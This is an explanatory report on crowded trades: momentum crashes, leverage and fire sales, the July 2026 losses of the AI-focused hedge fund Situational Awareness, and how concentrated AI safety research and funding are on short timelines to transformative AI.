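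That calculation is rough because it assumes that an order twice as large moves the price twice as far, while the researchers expect the effect to grow more slowly. The evidence is also much stronger for momentum than for the two other strategies they tested, which buy cheap stocks and small companies. The trend is easier to trust because the correlation between market orders and momentum trades rose clearly from 2012 to 2018. The six researchers, who all had ties to the investment firm Capital Fund Management, add that other versions of momentum were less crowded and still profitable.

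Falling returns are the best-supported effect of crowding because two different methods lead to that conclusion. McLean and Pontiff observed the fall in returns but could only infer that crowding was present. Volpati and colleagues detected crowding itself, then had to estimate its effect on profits.

### Momentum and its crashes

McLean and Pontiff measured a decline in returns of about a third of a percentage point a month. A momentum strategy would have lost 74 percent in August 1932 alone.

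In *Momentum crashes*, Daniel and Moskowitz (2016) examined the strategy on American stocks from 1927 to early 2013. Each month they ranked stocks by their returns over the past year, leaving out the most recent month because very recent price moves tend to reverse. The strategy bought the top tenth, the *winners*, and shorted the bottom tenth, the *losers*. It did very well on average. The winners beat Treasury bills (short-term loans to the US government) by about 15 percent a year, while the losers trailed them by 2.5 percent.

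The worst losses came when the market recovered from a deep fall. Daniel and Moskowitz give these returns for two of the episodes:

| | Whole market | Past winners | Past losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 1932 | +82% | +32% | +232% |
| March to May 2009 | +26% | +8% | +163% |

Winners and losers both rose in each episode, but momentum investors lost money because the losers, which they had sold short, rose much more. The market rose in each of the strategy's 15 worst months, and 14 of those months came after the market had fallen over the previous two years.

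Daniel and Moskowitz explain this with *beta*, which measures how far a stock tends to move when the whole market moves by 1 percent. After a market crash, the stocks that fell furthest (the losers) mostly have high betas, and the ones that held up best (the winners) have low betas. A momentum investor who buys the winners and shorts the losers has therefore made a large bet against the market, perhaps without intending to. Daniel and Moskowitz find that after a major decline, the losers' beta can rise above 3 and the winners' can fall below 0.5. With betas of exactly 3 and 0.5, a 10 percent rise in the market would raise the losers by 30 percent and the winners by 5 percent, so the investor would lose 25 percent.

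The bet was also lopsided after a two-year fall in the market. The strategy then tended to gain about 0.7 percent when the market dropped by 1 percent, but to lose about 1.5 percent when it rose by 1 percent. Debt may be part of the reason. A company with assets of $100 million and debts of $95 million would leave its shareholders $5 million if it closed today. If the assets gain 10 percent, the shareholders' part grows to $15 million. If the assets lose 10 percent, the shareholders get nothing, but the lenders bear the rest of the loss. Shorting such shares is dangerous because their value can rise by much more than it can fall. In March 2009 the losers included Citigroup, Ford and General Motors, and the average loser had fallen 84 percent from its peak.

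Debt can't be the whole explanation, because Daniel and Moskowitz find the same lopsided pattern in momentum strategies for currencies, commodities and government bonds. They leave the cause open, but their account of the 1932 and 2009 crashes doesn't depend on crowding. On their figures, even the world's only momentum investor would have been short the shares of nearly bankrupt companies when the market rebounded in March 2009.

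These crashes also developed differently from the one in August 2007, after which the quant portfolios soon regained most of their losses. Momentum crashes lasted for months, and the losses were not recovered. Over the four years from March 2009, the losers earned more than twice as much as the winners. A temporary rush to close positions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, although short-sellers who hurried to buy back the losers may well have added to it.

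These crashes are partly predictable because they follow market falls and periods of high *volatility*, when prices swing widely. Daniel and Moskowitz tested a version of momentum that took smaller positions when they forecast poor results. For the same risk, it earned about twice as much as the ordinary version.

### Can a crowd cause a crash by itself?

A crowd could also cause lasting losses by pushing prices past their proper level. Momentum investors are especially likely to do this because they have no independent estimate of what a share is worth. They buy because the price has risen, which pushes it up further and may lead other momentum investors to buy too. When news about the companies eventually shows that the prices are too high, the prices fall, and there is no reason for them to recover.

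Lou and Polk (2013) looked for signs of such a crowd in the returns themselves. If the same investors are buying all the winners and shorting all the losers, the stocks in a momentum portfolio should move together more than usual. Lou and Polk called this extra co-movement *comomentum*. *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns* (Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke, 2020) reports that they found comomentum to be higher when institutions own more of the winners, and that high comomentum tends to precede poor momentum returns. A crowd that had pushed prices too far would produce this pattern.

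Stocks can also move together for reasons unrelated to who owns them. Many of the losers in early 2009 were banks and carmakers, and news about the crisis would have affected them all. The link to ownership is also fairly weak evidence, because institutions came to own more of almost everything as the investment industry grew.

Barroso and colleagues argue the opposite. They began with a model in which some *informed* investors know which companies have good news. Momentum investors try to work out the news from the price. A third group assumes that price moves mean nothing and trades against them. On average, each group has a third of the money, but momentum investors can't see how much each group actually has. Jeremy Stein had emphasized this difficulty in an earlier model.

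In one version of the model, momentum investors simply assume that the shares are at their average. Since two-thirds of the money should then be following the news, directly or indirectly, they expect the price to move two-thirds of the way to its proper level. If they see a 6 percent rise, they conclude that the news is worth 9 percent. But if there are more momentum investors than usual, part of the 6 percent comes from their own buying. They overestimate the news, buy more, see a larger rise and raise their estimate again. This process ends with

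price move / true value of the news = (2/3) × informed share / (2/3 − momentum share)

as long as the momentum share is below two-thirds. The next table keeps the informed share at 30 percent and changes only the size of the momentum crowd. The last column shows what would happen if everyone could see how large the crowd was.

| Momentum investors' share of the money | Price move when they assume an average crowd | Price move when they know the size of the crowd |
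|---|---|---|
| 33% | 60% of the news | 63% of the news |
| 50% | 120% | 80% |
| 60% | 300% | 90% |

When momentum investors have a 60 percent share but assume the crowd is of average size, they push the price three times as far as the news justifies, and it crashes when the truth comes out. If they can see how large the crowd is, the price never goes past the level the news justifies.

Barroso and colleagues then show that momentum investors can avoid a crash without knowing how many others are making the same trade. An investor who understands the model knows that a very large price move is more likely to come from other momentum investors than from very good news, so it makes sense to buy less eagerly as the move gets larger. When all the momentum investors in the model reason this way, crowding makes prices less accurate but doesn't cause crashes.

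Whether crowds cause crashes therefore depends on how investors behave. Barroso and colleagues studied this using the shareholdings that large American institutions must report every quarter. They counted an institution as a momentum investor if its trades had matched recent price moves for four quarters in a row. About 10 percent of institutions qualified at any time, compared with the 6 percent expected by chance. The researchers measured crowding in six ways, based on the number of momentum investors, the money they managed and the amount they traded.

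Larger crowds reliably preceded lower momentum returns, which is more evidence that crowding erodes returns. Very bad quarters seemed slightly more common after the crowd had grown, but no more than one would expect if crowding had lowered all returns a little. Barroso and colleagues also ran 36 tests of whether crowding came before wider price swings, more extreme returns or returns skewed towards large losses. Crash risk after crowding was higher in one test and lower in nine, by statistically significant amounts. Institutions seem to have left the strategy when it became volatile and, if anything, were already pulling back before the crash of 2009.

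This is good evidence against a simple rule that larger crowds mean worse crashes, but it has an important gap because the quarterly reports cover only the shares that institutions own. Daniel and Moskowitz found that momentum crashes come mostly from shares that investors have shorted. Barroso and colleagues reply that an institution is unlikely to follow momentum with its purchases and do the opposite with its short positions, and that most institutions in their sample short very little. That is a fair defense of how they classified institutions, but it doesn't help much if the dangerous crowd consists of hedge funds with large short positions.

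Evidence from Germany also points the other way. Barroso and colleagues cite work by Baltzer, Jank and Smajlbegovic, who found that institutions' sales of losers peaked just before the 2009 crash. The dispute is partly about which investors to count as the crowd. Barroso and colleagues reply that the study counted every institution that sold, including those whose own rules forced them to sell failing companies, and that only deliberate momentum investors create the feedback in the model.

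The model may have a counterpart in research, although Barroso and colleagues don't discuss one. Someone who moves to short-timelines work because many respected colleagues have done so is treating their choices as evidence about AI. If the colleagues moved for the same reason, their choices are weaker evidence than they seem, and everyone can grow more confident as the crowd grows, even if no one has learned anything new. Researchers can correct for this much as the investors in the model do, by giving less weight to a colleague's choice when it may be a reaction to the crowd, and unlike traders, they can also ask the colleague why they moved.

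### When the crowd has borrowed

Barroso and colleagues left borrowing out of their tests, and they say their results don't contradict the usual explanation of August 2007, which combines crowding with funding problems. They also cite Brown and colleagues, whose evidence suggests that concentrated positions worsen losses when markets are already in distress.

"Hedge Funds and Financial Stability", a chapter of the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026*, studies this combination. The chapter uses data on more than 25,000 hedge funds in 78 countries since 1990, according to *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks* (Peck, 2026). It combines information about what funds own, how much they borrow and when their investors withdraw money, and compares the stocks most exposed to crowded hedge fund positions with the least exposed.

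*Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in periods of market stress, the most exposed stocks had about 10 percentage points more volatility than the least exposed, and their falls from peak to bottom were about four percentage points deeper. If the least exposed stocks fell by 20 percent, the most exposed would have fallen by about 24 percent. Falls were also larger for stocks exposed to funds that had borrowed more or whose investors tended to withdraw at the same time. The effects were stronger where heavy borrowing and crowded positions coincided.

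Comparing more and less crowded stocks would not by itself prove that crowding caused the difference, because hedge funds may prefer volatile stocks, which would fall further in a crisis whoever owned them. The result for borrowing is more informative because it matches how forced selling works. A fund with debts has to sell after a loss, and its sales cause losses at other funds that hold the same stocks.

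This could also explain why Barroso and colleagues found so little. Their sample is mostly mutual funds, which have less freedom to borrow than hedge funds, and it covers both calm and troubled quarters. The IMF looked at hedge funds in periods of stress. Crowding may do little harm on its own most of the time, but a lot when lenders want their money back.

Hedge funds now borrow heavily. Peck puts their total assets at nearly $13 trillion and calculates that $7.7 trillion of this is borrowed, so they hold roughly $2.50 of assets for every dollar of investors' own money. That ratio is far below Long-Term Capital Management's 25 to 1, but it is an average, and individual funds may have borrowed much more. The overlap between the largest funds' holdings has also grown since 2022.

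Regulators can't easily tell how dangerous a particular crowd is. Nordqvist notes that the IMF found the information on funds' borrowing, trading partners and *derivatives* incomplete. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on another asset, and a fund can use them to take a large position without owning the asset. Academic researchers have the same difficulty, so they have had to look for signs of crowding in order flows, shares that move together and quarterly reports that omit short positions.

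Pressure to reduce borrowing quickly played an important part in at least five recent episodes of market stress, from the rush for cash in March 2020 to the turmoil over American tariffs in April 2025, according to *Understanding hedge fund leverage targeting and fire sales*. The paper adds that pension funds, insurance companies and ordinary investment funds report very little borrowing overall.

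## What happened in 2026 to investors who bet on rapid AI progress?

Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on rapid AI progress, lost about two-thirds of its value in July 2026 and had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to a competitor. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and expected AI to transform the world soon, a belief that also leads many safety researchers to choose their projects. He acted on it by buying shares that many other funds also owned, partly with borrowed money.

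### From an essay to a portfolio

Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. Later that year he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay arguing that AI might match human abilities in all areas much sooner than most people expected. He then started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million. His backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the trading firm Jane Street, according to The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called*.

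The fund predicted on its website that AI would be "the dominant driver of global market returns over the next decade" (CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *How 'Situational Awareness' Hedge Fund Dropped 67% in AI Stock Rout*). This goes further than the essay because it forecasts share returns as well as AI progress. Aschenbrenner also had to decide which companies would profit. Fortune (2026) inferred from the fund's March holdings that he expected electricity and computing power to be the scarce resources. The fund owned the fuel-cell company Bloom Energy, data-center companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and makers of memory chips such as SK Hynix and Sandisk. It also had a private stake in the AI company Anthropic and short positions in software companies such as Adobe.

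Other hedge funds had been buying the same kinds of shares. Their exposure to AI hardware in October 2025 was the highest since Goldman Sachs began tracking it in 2016, according to Reuters' *Hedge funds boost AI hardware bets to record highs, Goldman Sachs reports* (2025). Goldman Sachs (2026) calculated that, before costs, AI accounted for almost 85 percent of stock-picking funds' *alpha*, the part of a return that general market movements don't explain, in the first half of 2026. These funds had moved from chipmakers to power and data centers, and then to memory. Situational Awareness also held shares in all of these industries.

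For a while the trade paid extremely well. Situational Awareness gained 439 percent in the first half of 2026.

### July 2026

Some managers got out early. Hedgeweek reported, using Goldman Sachs data, that many stock pickers had been cutting their AI holdings quickly and that hedge funds' borrowing had fallen to its lowest level in a year. Investors were starting to doubt that AI companies could keep up their enormous spending. Nvidia's announcement of more than $750 billion in new AI deals and an unexpected advance by a Chinese AI developer added to those doubts, according to Hedgeweek's review of July's results (2026).

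On Friday, July 24, Aschenbrenner told his investors that the fund had "not been immune" to the falling prices. He said it was one of the best times to buy since early 2025 and invited them to add money on August 1. The following Tuesday, SK Hynix fell 14.7 percent and Samsung 13.4 percent in Seoul, according to The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses*.

The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*. Other reports put its leverage at about 4 to 1, which usually means only three borrowed dollars. The difference matters because a fund with leverage of L to 1 loses everything if its assets fall by

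1 / L

At 4 to 1 leverage, a 25 percent fall in the value of its holdings would wipe out the fund's capital. If the fund had borrowed four dollars for each dollar of capital, its leverage was 5 to 1, and a 20 percent fall would be enough. Sandisk's shares fell 56 percent in little more than a month. Even an investor who was certain the shares would recover could not have held them through that fall with so much debt.

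Banks demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further, as in the selling spirals of 1998 and 2007. In a letter to investors seen by Reuters (Sen and Saini, 2026), he compared this to a bank run, "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability", and wrote that shares publicly associated with the fund had come under particular pressure.

Accounts differ on whether other traders deliberately attacked the fund. The Journal reported that rivals worked out what the fund owned and shorted those shares, expecting that it would have to sell. The data firm S3 rejected the idea that predatory short-sellers had targeted the fund, according to the PULSE headline *Situational Awareness Not Target of Predatory Shorts, S3 Says* (2026). The banks' demands and the fund's own sales were enough to start a spiral, so it could have happened without a deliberate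 attack.

On Wednesday, July 29, executives from the hedge fund Citadel contacted Situational Awareness, then spent the night studying its positions and how easily they could be sold. Citadel bought most of the public portfolio before the market opened on Thursday. Herbst-Bayliss, Saini and Sen reported for Reuters that the fund's public shares were worth $16 billion. Citadel paid over 10 percent less than the market price, so if it had bought all $16 billion, the discount alone would have cost Situational Awareness's investors at least $1.6 billion. Aschenbrenner repaid the lenders and kept the stake in Anthropic.

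Several of the shares rose sharply that Thursday. *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* (Sosnick, 2026) calls this a relief rally, because traders knew a forced seller had left the market. Good results from Microsoft had also lifted technology shares that morning, so the end of the selling may explain only part of the rise.

The 67 percent loss for July is well supported, because Reuters saw the letter to investors. The Journal relied on a person who had seen it, according to its report in The Currency. The account of the overnight talks comes from five unnamed people, and Citadel and Situational Awareness declined to comment on it. The figures for the fund's borrowing, the discount and the $10 billion it had left come from the Journal, and neither firm has published accounts to confirm them.

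### How large was the fund?

Reports of the fund's size vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| Reported figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $13.7 billion | End of March | US-listed holdings, including options |
| $24 billion | Late July | The fund as a whole, measure unclear |
| $45 billion | Start of July | "Capital" in some reports and "assets" in others |
| $16 billion | End of July | Public shares shortly before the sale |
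| $10 billion | After the sale | What remained, mostly private investments |

The first figure comes from a *13F*, a form on which large American investment firms list certain holdings every quarter. It includes $8.46 billion of put options on chip companies, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026). A *put option* is a right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value when the shares fall. The form lists the value of the shares each option covers, which can be many times what the fund paid for the option. The puts would have helped in July if the fund still held them, but the March form doesn't show whether it did.

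The $45 billion that CNBC reported is probably more than the fund's own capital. The fund reportedly had $10 billion left after losing 67 percent in July. If that is right, it started the month with about $30 billion in capital, unless investors added or withdrew a lot of money during the month. The other $15 billion may have been assets bought on credit.

That would mean only $1.50 of assets per dollar of capital, far less than the Journal's borrowing figures imply. The higher ratio might apply to only part of the portfolio, or might also count short positions and derivatives. The best estimate from these reports is about $30 billion of capital, but they don't fully agree.

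### Results and the forecast for 2028

The fund lost 65 percent after fees from July to September but was still up 88.5 percent for the year. *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reports both figures from a letter Aschenbrenner wrote to investors on November 24. They are consistent, because a 439 percent gain followed by a 65 percent loss leaves a gain of about 88.5 percent. However, investors' returns depended heavily on when they joined.

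| Date in 2026 | $100 invested on January 1 | $100 invested on July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| End of June | $539 | $100 (start) |
| End of July | about $180 | $33 |
| End of September | $188.50 | $35 |

Someone who invested on July 1 would need the fund to nearly triple from its September level to get their money back.

Aschenbrenner hasn't changed his mind about AI. In the November letter he predicted "full-on superintelligence", or AI far more capable than people, in 2028. But the fund stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, and he was looking for an experienced chief risk officer. He wrote that the fund would accept volatility but never a risk to its survival, "even if we are totally wrong". He may borrow again, though less than before.

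Jane Street, one of the fund's backers, also lost about $15 billion in July, its first losing month in roughly a decade, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). An unnamed source cited in the article blamed both the firm's stake in Situational Awareness and bad bets on Asian shares. A Jane Street partner wrote in an internal note that the firm had closed much of its risk in the areas where it lost money and had taken less risk in other strategies too. A loss in AI shares therefore led Jane Street to pull back from unrelated markets, although it was still having a record year.

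### The October sell-off

AI shares fell again in October after an unexpectedly high American inflation figure raised fears of higher interest rates, which hurt companies that need a lot of capital. In Goldman Sachs's data on about 100 AI-related companies, hedge funds sold more shares than they bought on every trading day from October 8 to 14. Stock-picking funds lost 2.9 percent in the week to October 15 but were up 14.3 percent for the year, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026).

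This sell-off looks less like forced selling than the one in July. Most of it came from funds selling shares they owned, with relatively little new short selling. The funds put the money into healthcare companies and makers of everyday goods, whereas a fund meeting a margin call would have needed the cash for its lenders. Some funds may still have been forced to sell.

Goldman Sachs also found that very different funds had begun to lose money on the same days. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, there was no day when stock pickers, quant funds and *multi-strategy* funds (which divide their money among many teams) each lost more than 0.8 percent. In 2026 it happened on February 4, July 28 and October 15.

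Losing money on the same day doesn't prove that funds hold the same shares, as a simulation by Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, helps to show. In their model, each of two funds has the return

r = μ + βF + √(1 − β²) × ε

where μ is the average return, F is a signal that both funds trade on, and ε is luck that affects only one of them. A larger β means that the funds depend more on the shared signal, and the correlation between their returns is β². Both funds lose money 39 percent of the time in calm markets and 79 percent of the time under stress. Aldridge and Krawciw emphasize that β roughly doubles, from 0.46 to 0.90. But they also assume that each fund's own chance of a loss rises from 60 to 85 percent. Two completely unrelated funds with those odds would both lose 36 percent of the time in calm markets and 72 percent under stress,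 so the shared signal explains only a small part of the increase.

The three days in 2026 are better evidence of crowding than that comparison might suggest, because earlier bad days, even during the tariff turmoil of April 2025, didn't produce losses of that size in all three types of fund at once. The losses at computer-driven and multi-strategy funds are still odd, since Goldman Sachs had found that AI contributed much less to their gains. They may have owned more AI shares than those gains implied, or other funds may have reduced risk by selling shares that these funds also owned, as in August 2007.

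Over the whole of October, Value Aligned Research Advisors, another fund focused on AI, lost 33 percent, while Citadel's main fund gained 1.7 percent, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses* (2026).

### Being right about AI and being able to wait

Neither the gain of 439 percent nor the near-failure of Situational Awareness showed whether the forecast of rapid AI progress was right. The forecast of superintelligence in 2028 is about AI systems, while share prices in 2026 mostly reflected what investors expected companies to earn. AI systems kept improving, and in the week Situational Awareness nearly failed, The AI Daily Brief described revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic as surging.

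An investor can be right that AI will progress rapidly and still choose the wrong shares. Rapid progress might need fewer chips than expected, or the profits might go to other companies. The Chinese advance in July made some investors less confident in the companies that Aschenbrenner had invested in. Even if he had identified the companies that would profit most, their share prices might already have reflected most of those profits.

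The Decoder blames the fund's losses on borrowing and notes that the build-out of chips and power Aschenbrenner predicted is under way. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, also blames Aschenbrenner's risk management and says he may well be right about AI. Both are right that the debt turned a bad month into a near-collapse. Without it, the fund could have kept its shares for Thursday's rally.

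But later prices make it harder to say that the share picks themselves were good. Nebius, one of the shares the fund held in July, fell another 35 percent in October. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, by the end of September the fund was again betting on Nebius, through options that would gain if the price rose. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it kept that bet in October. An investor who had bought Nebius without borrowing could have kept the shares, but would still have needed the price to recover.

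Suppose a safety researcher who shared Aschenbrenner's forecast had begun a two-year project in June 2026 that would be useful only if superintelligence arrived in 2028. The July crash would not have directly affected the project's value, which didn't depend on the price of chip shares. With no lenders to repay, the researcher could have kept working until the forecast came true or failed, unless the crash cut off their funding.

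The researcher would also have had less warning of a mistake and fewer ways to limit the damage. Aschenbrenner found out within weeks that his position was too risky, and he sold it at a 10 percent discount to its market value. If 2028 passes without superintelligence, the researcher can reuse what they learned but can't get back the two years they spent.

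## How concentrated is AI safety research on short timelines?

Nobody has measured how much AI safety research depends on transformative AI arriving soon. A few funders supply most of the money, and the largest of them cites shorter timelines as a reason to spend faster. The research covers dozens of methods, and much of it might still be useful if transformative AI arrives later.

### People and research lines

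Organizations known for AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. These figures are guesses based on the websites of just over 100 organizations, and they leave out people in universities and companies who do safety work under another name. The count lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, for example, but one of the center's members put the number at about 18.

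The definition of safety work affects the count more than these errors do. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on *iterative alignment*, which means adjusting a model until its outputs improve. The count of 600 technical researchers includes only 85 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Adding the rest of the company teams might nearly double the count.

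Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also sorts papers and posts from November 30, 2024 to November 30, 2025 into research lines. The table adds up the entries under the review's 74 headings, leaving out the separate lists for AI companies.

| Kind of research | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping, monitoring and controlling what models do | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside models | 202 | 26% |
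| Tests of what models can do and how they misbehave | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Groups of AI systems, and AI's place in society | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain other AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

Transformer argues that research is concentrated in a few small clusters and should be spread more widely. The table supports this for broad kinds of research, where the top three have 79 percent of the entries. Individual lines of research are less concentrated. The largest, attacking current models to see what they will do, has 57 entries, or 7 percent of the total, and the ten largest together have 36 percent.

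The review is a rough guide. Its compilers say they are not specialists in most of these subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. They also left out policy, security and the misuse of AI. A reader from AE Studio, which has an entry in the review, reported that the links to its work were correct but the titles were made up. The overall proportions are probably more reliable than the details. Interpretability accounts for 28 percent of the AI safety papers that the three main machine learning conferences have accepted since 2019, which is close to the review's 26 percent.

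### Who pays for it

Funding is much more concentrated than research methods. The mid-2026 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates how much each main donor gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. These are the five largest donors it lists.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
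| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. On these figures, it supplied over 70 percent of the listed funders' total in 2025 and will supply about 56 percent in 2026. Its giving has more than doubled, but its share is falling because other large donors have arrived.

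The figures for 2026 are projections. Longview's figure is double its total for the first half of the year, and Longview mostly advises other donors. The OpenAI Foundation's figure includes work on biosecurity and on how AI affects young people. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, which also means that the number of funders overstates the number of independent opinions. For example, Lightcone Commons, a new fund, is starting with money from Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, who already finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

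Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million in technical safety, security and field-building grants in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. These totals are lower than the *Bulletin*'s, probably because the *Bulletin* counted a wider set of grants. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

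Small funds that take applications from anyone have far less money than Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which runs it. Coefficient Giving now commits more than that in an average two weeks. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is starting with about $1 million. EA Funds argues that many funders decide what should exist and then look for someone to build it, whereas an open fund can find projects that no funder had thought of. If so, losing small open funds would narrow the range of ideas more than you would expect from their budgets.

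But these funders don't control most of the published research. Only about one in six safety papers accepted at two major machine learning conferences in 2026 had a visible link to a known safety organization or funder. The true share is somewhat higher because some links are hard to detect. Many of the other authors may never have used a forecast about transformative AI to choose a project.

### When forecasters expect transformative AI

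The best-known forecasters with short timelines shortened them further in 2026. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date, by which he thinks there is a 50% chance of this happening, from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter again.

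The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50 percent.

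The new forecast relies heavily on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modeling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

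Other forecasts of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work, differ by decades. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several of them. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which includes AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2050 in a survey from April and May.

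| Forecast | Date made | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report* | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best humans | Probably 2027 |
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | AI able to take over the world if it wanted to, and doubling the speed of scientific progress | Median 2038 |
| LEAP panel | April and May 2026 | AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

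Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A company could automate its AI research years before AI met LEAP's standard in law, medicine and everything else. The panel also answered six months before Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of METR's estimate.

Recent experience favors the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd has some stake in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he found that his own forecasts were too slow as well. His results are a reason to treat the LEAP median as too late, but they don't show by how much,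 because a forecaster can misjudge the next 18 months and still be right about 2050.

A single date also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. Ord's 80 percent range, published by Forethought, runs from 3 to 100 years. In the same article, he reports that Kokotajlo at the time saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would not match top experts at almost all mental work until after 2050.

### Signs that the field leans towards short timelines

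In 2025 the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours shifted its focus towards helping people work on the risks of AGI. In 2026 Coefficient Giving said its AI grantmaking was urgent mainly because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and because it expects a wave of new donations and wants organizations to be ready to use them. The second reason would be a reason to expand now even if timelines are longer.

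Coefficient Giving also has a team for projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon, according to its profile of the team's leader, *Claire Zabel*. This is the clearest example of money set aside for short timelines, but Coefficient Giving hasn't said how much the team spends, and it describes its other AI teams as hedging across different timelines.

In Forethought's article, Ord has the impression that people make many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. He suspects that the field may have gone beyond hedging against short timelines and begun to bet on them. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the field is working on.

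His caution is justified, because calling for work is different from doing it. People usually call for work they think is missing. A hundred essays asking for emergency plans for 2027 could mean that many people are writing such plans or that hardly anyone is.

The motive for starting a project can also be a misleading sign of whether the project depends on short timelines. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a grantmaking team reports that shorter timelines have led it to put more effort into creating new organizations by finding a gap, recruiting a founder and helping the project start quickly. Yet Ord lists founding an organization among the activities that often take years to pay off. A new group of independent auditors might publish its first useful report in 2027 and still be checking AI companies in 2045. It would be useful even if the forecast that influenced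 the decision to start it turned out to be wrong.

Coefficient Giving similarly says that most of its own work would be worth doing under long timelines. A funder has an obvious interest in believing this, but some of its largest grants support the claim, because they fund projects that look like they would still be useful after 2030. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new organization for rigorous alignment research, and $10 million towards an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

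Counting research lines can make a field look more varied than it is. Under interpretability, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists separate lines for breaking a model's internal signals into recognizable concepts, working out its algorithms, and steering it by changing those signals. All of these might lose much of their value if future AI works very differently from current neural networks. The review also includes a small line of theoretical research motivated by this worry.

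That shared assumption is closely tied to timelines. AI that arrives in 2028 will probably resemble today's models, but AI that arrives much later may not. Ord notes that nine years before he wrote, neither large language models nor the *transformer*, the design behind them, existed. A researcher who studies the insides of current models may therefore be betting on short timelines without having any opinion about when advanced AI will arrive.

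### A test for dependence on short timelines

A better measure would look at what each project needs to be true. It could work in three steps:

1. List the assumptions under which the project would be useful.
2. Estimate how useful it would be if transformative AI came in 3, 10 or 25 years.
3. Compare the answers across projects to see how much they overlap.

Arb Research has done part of the first step by writing a "theory of change" for many research lines. The one for iterative alignment lists many assumptions, including that language models might become AGI and that it is hard for a model to deceive people without practice. For monitoring a model's written reasoning, the main assumption is that the text continues to reflect how the model reaches its answers.

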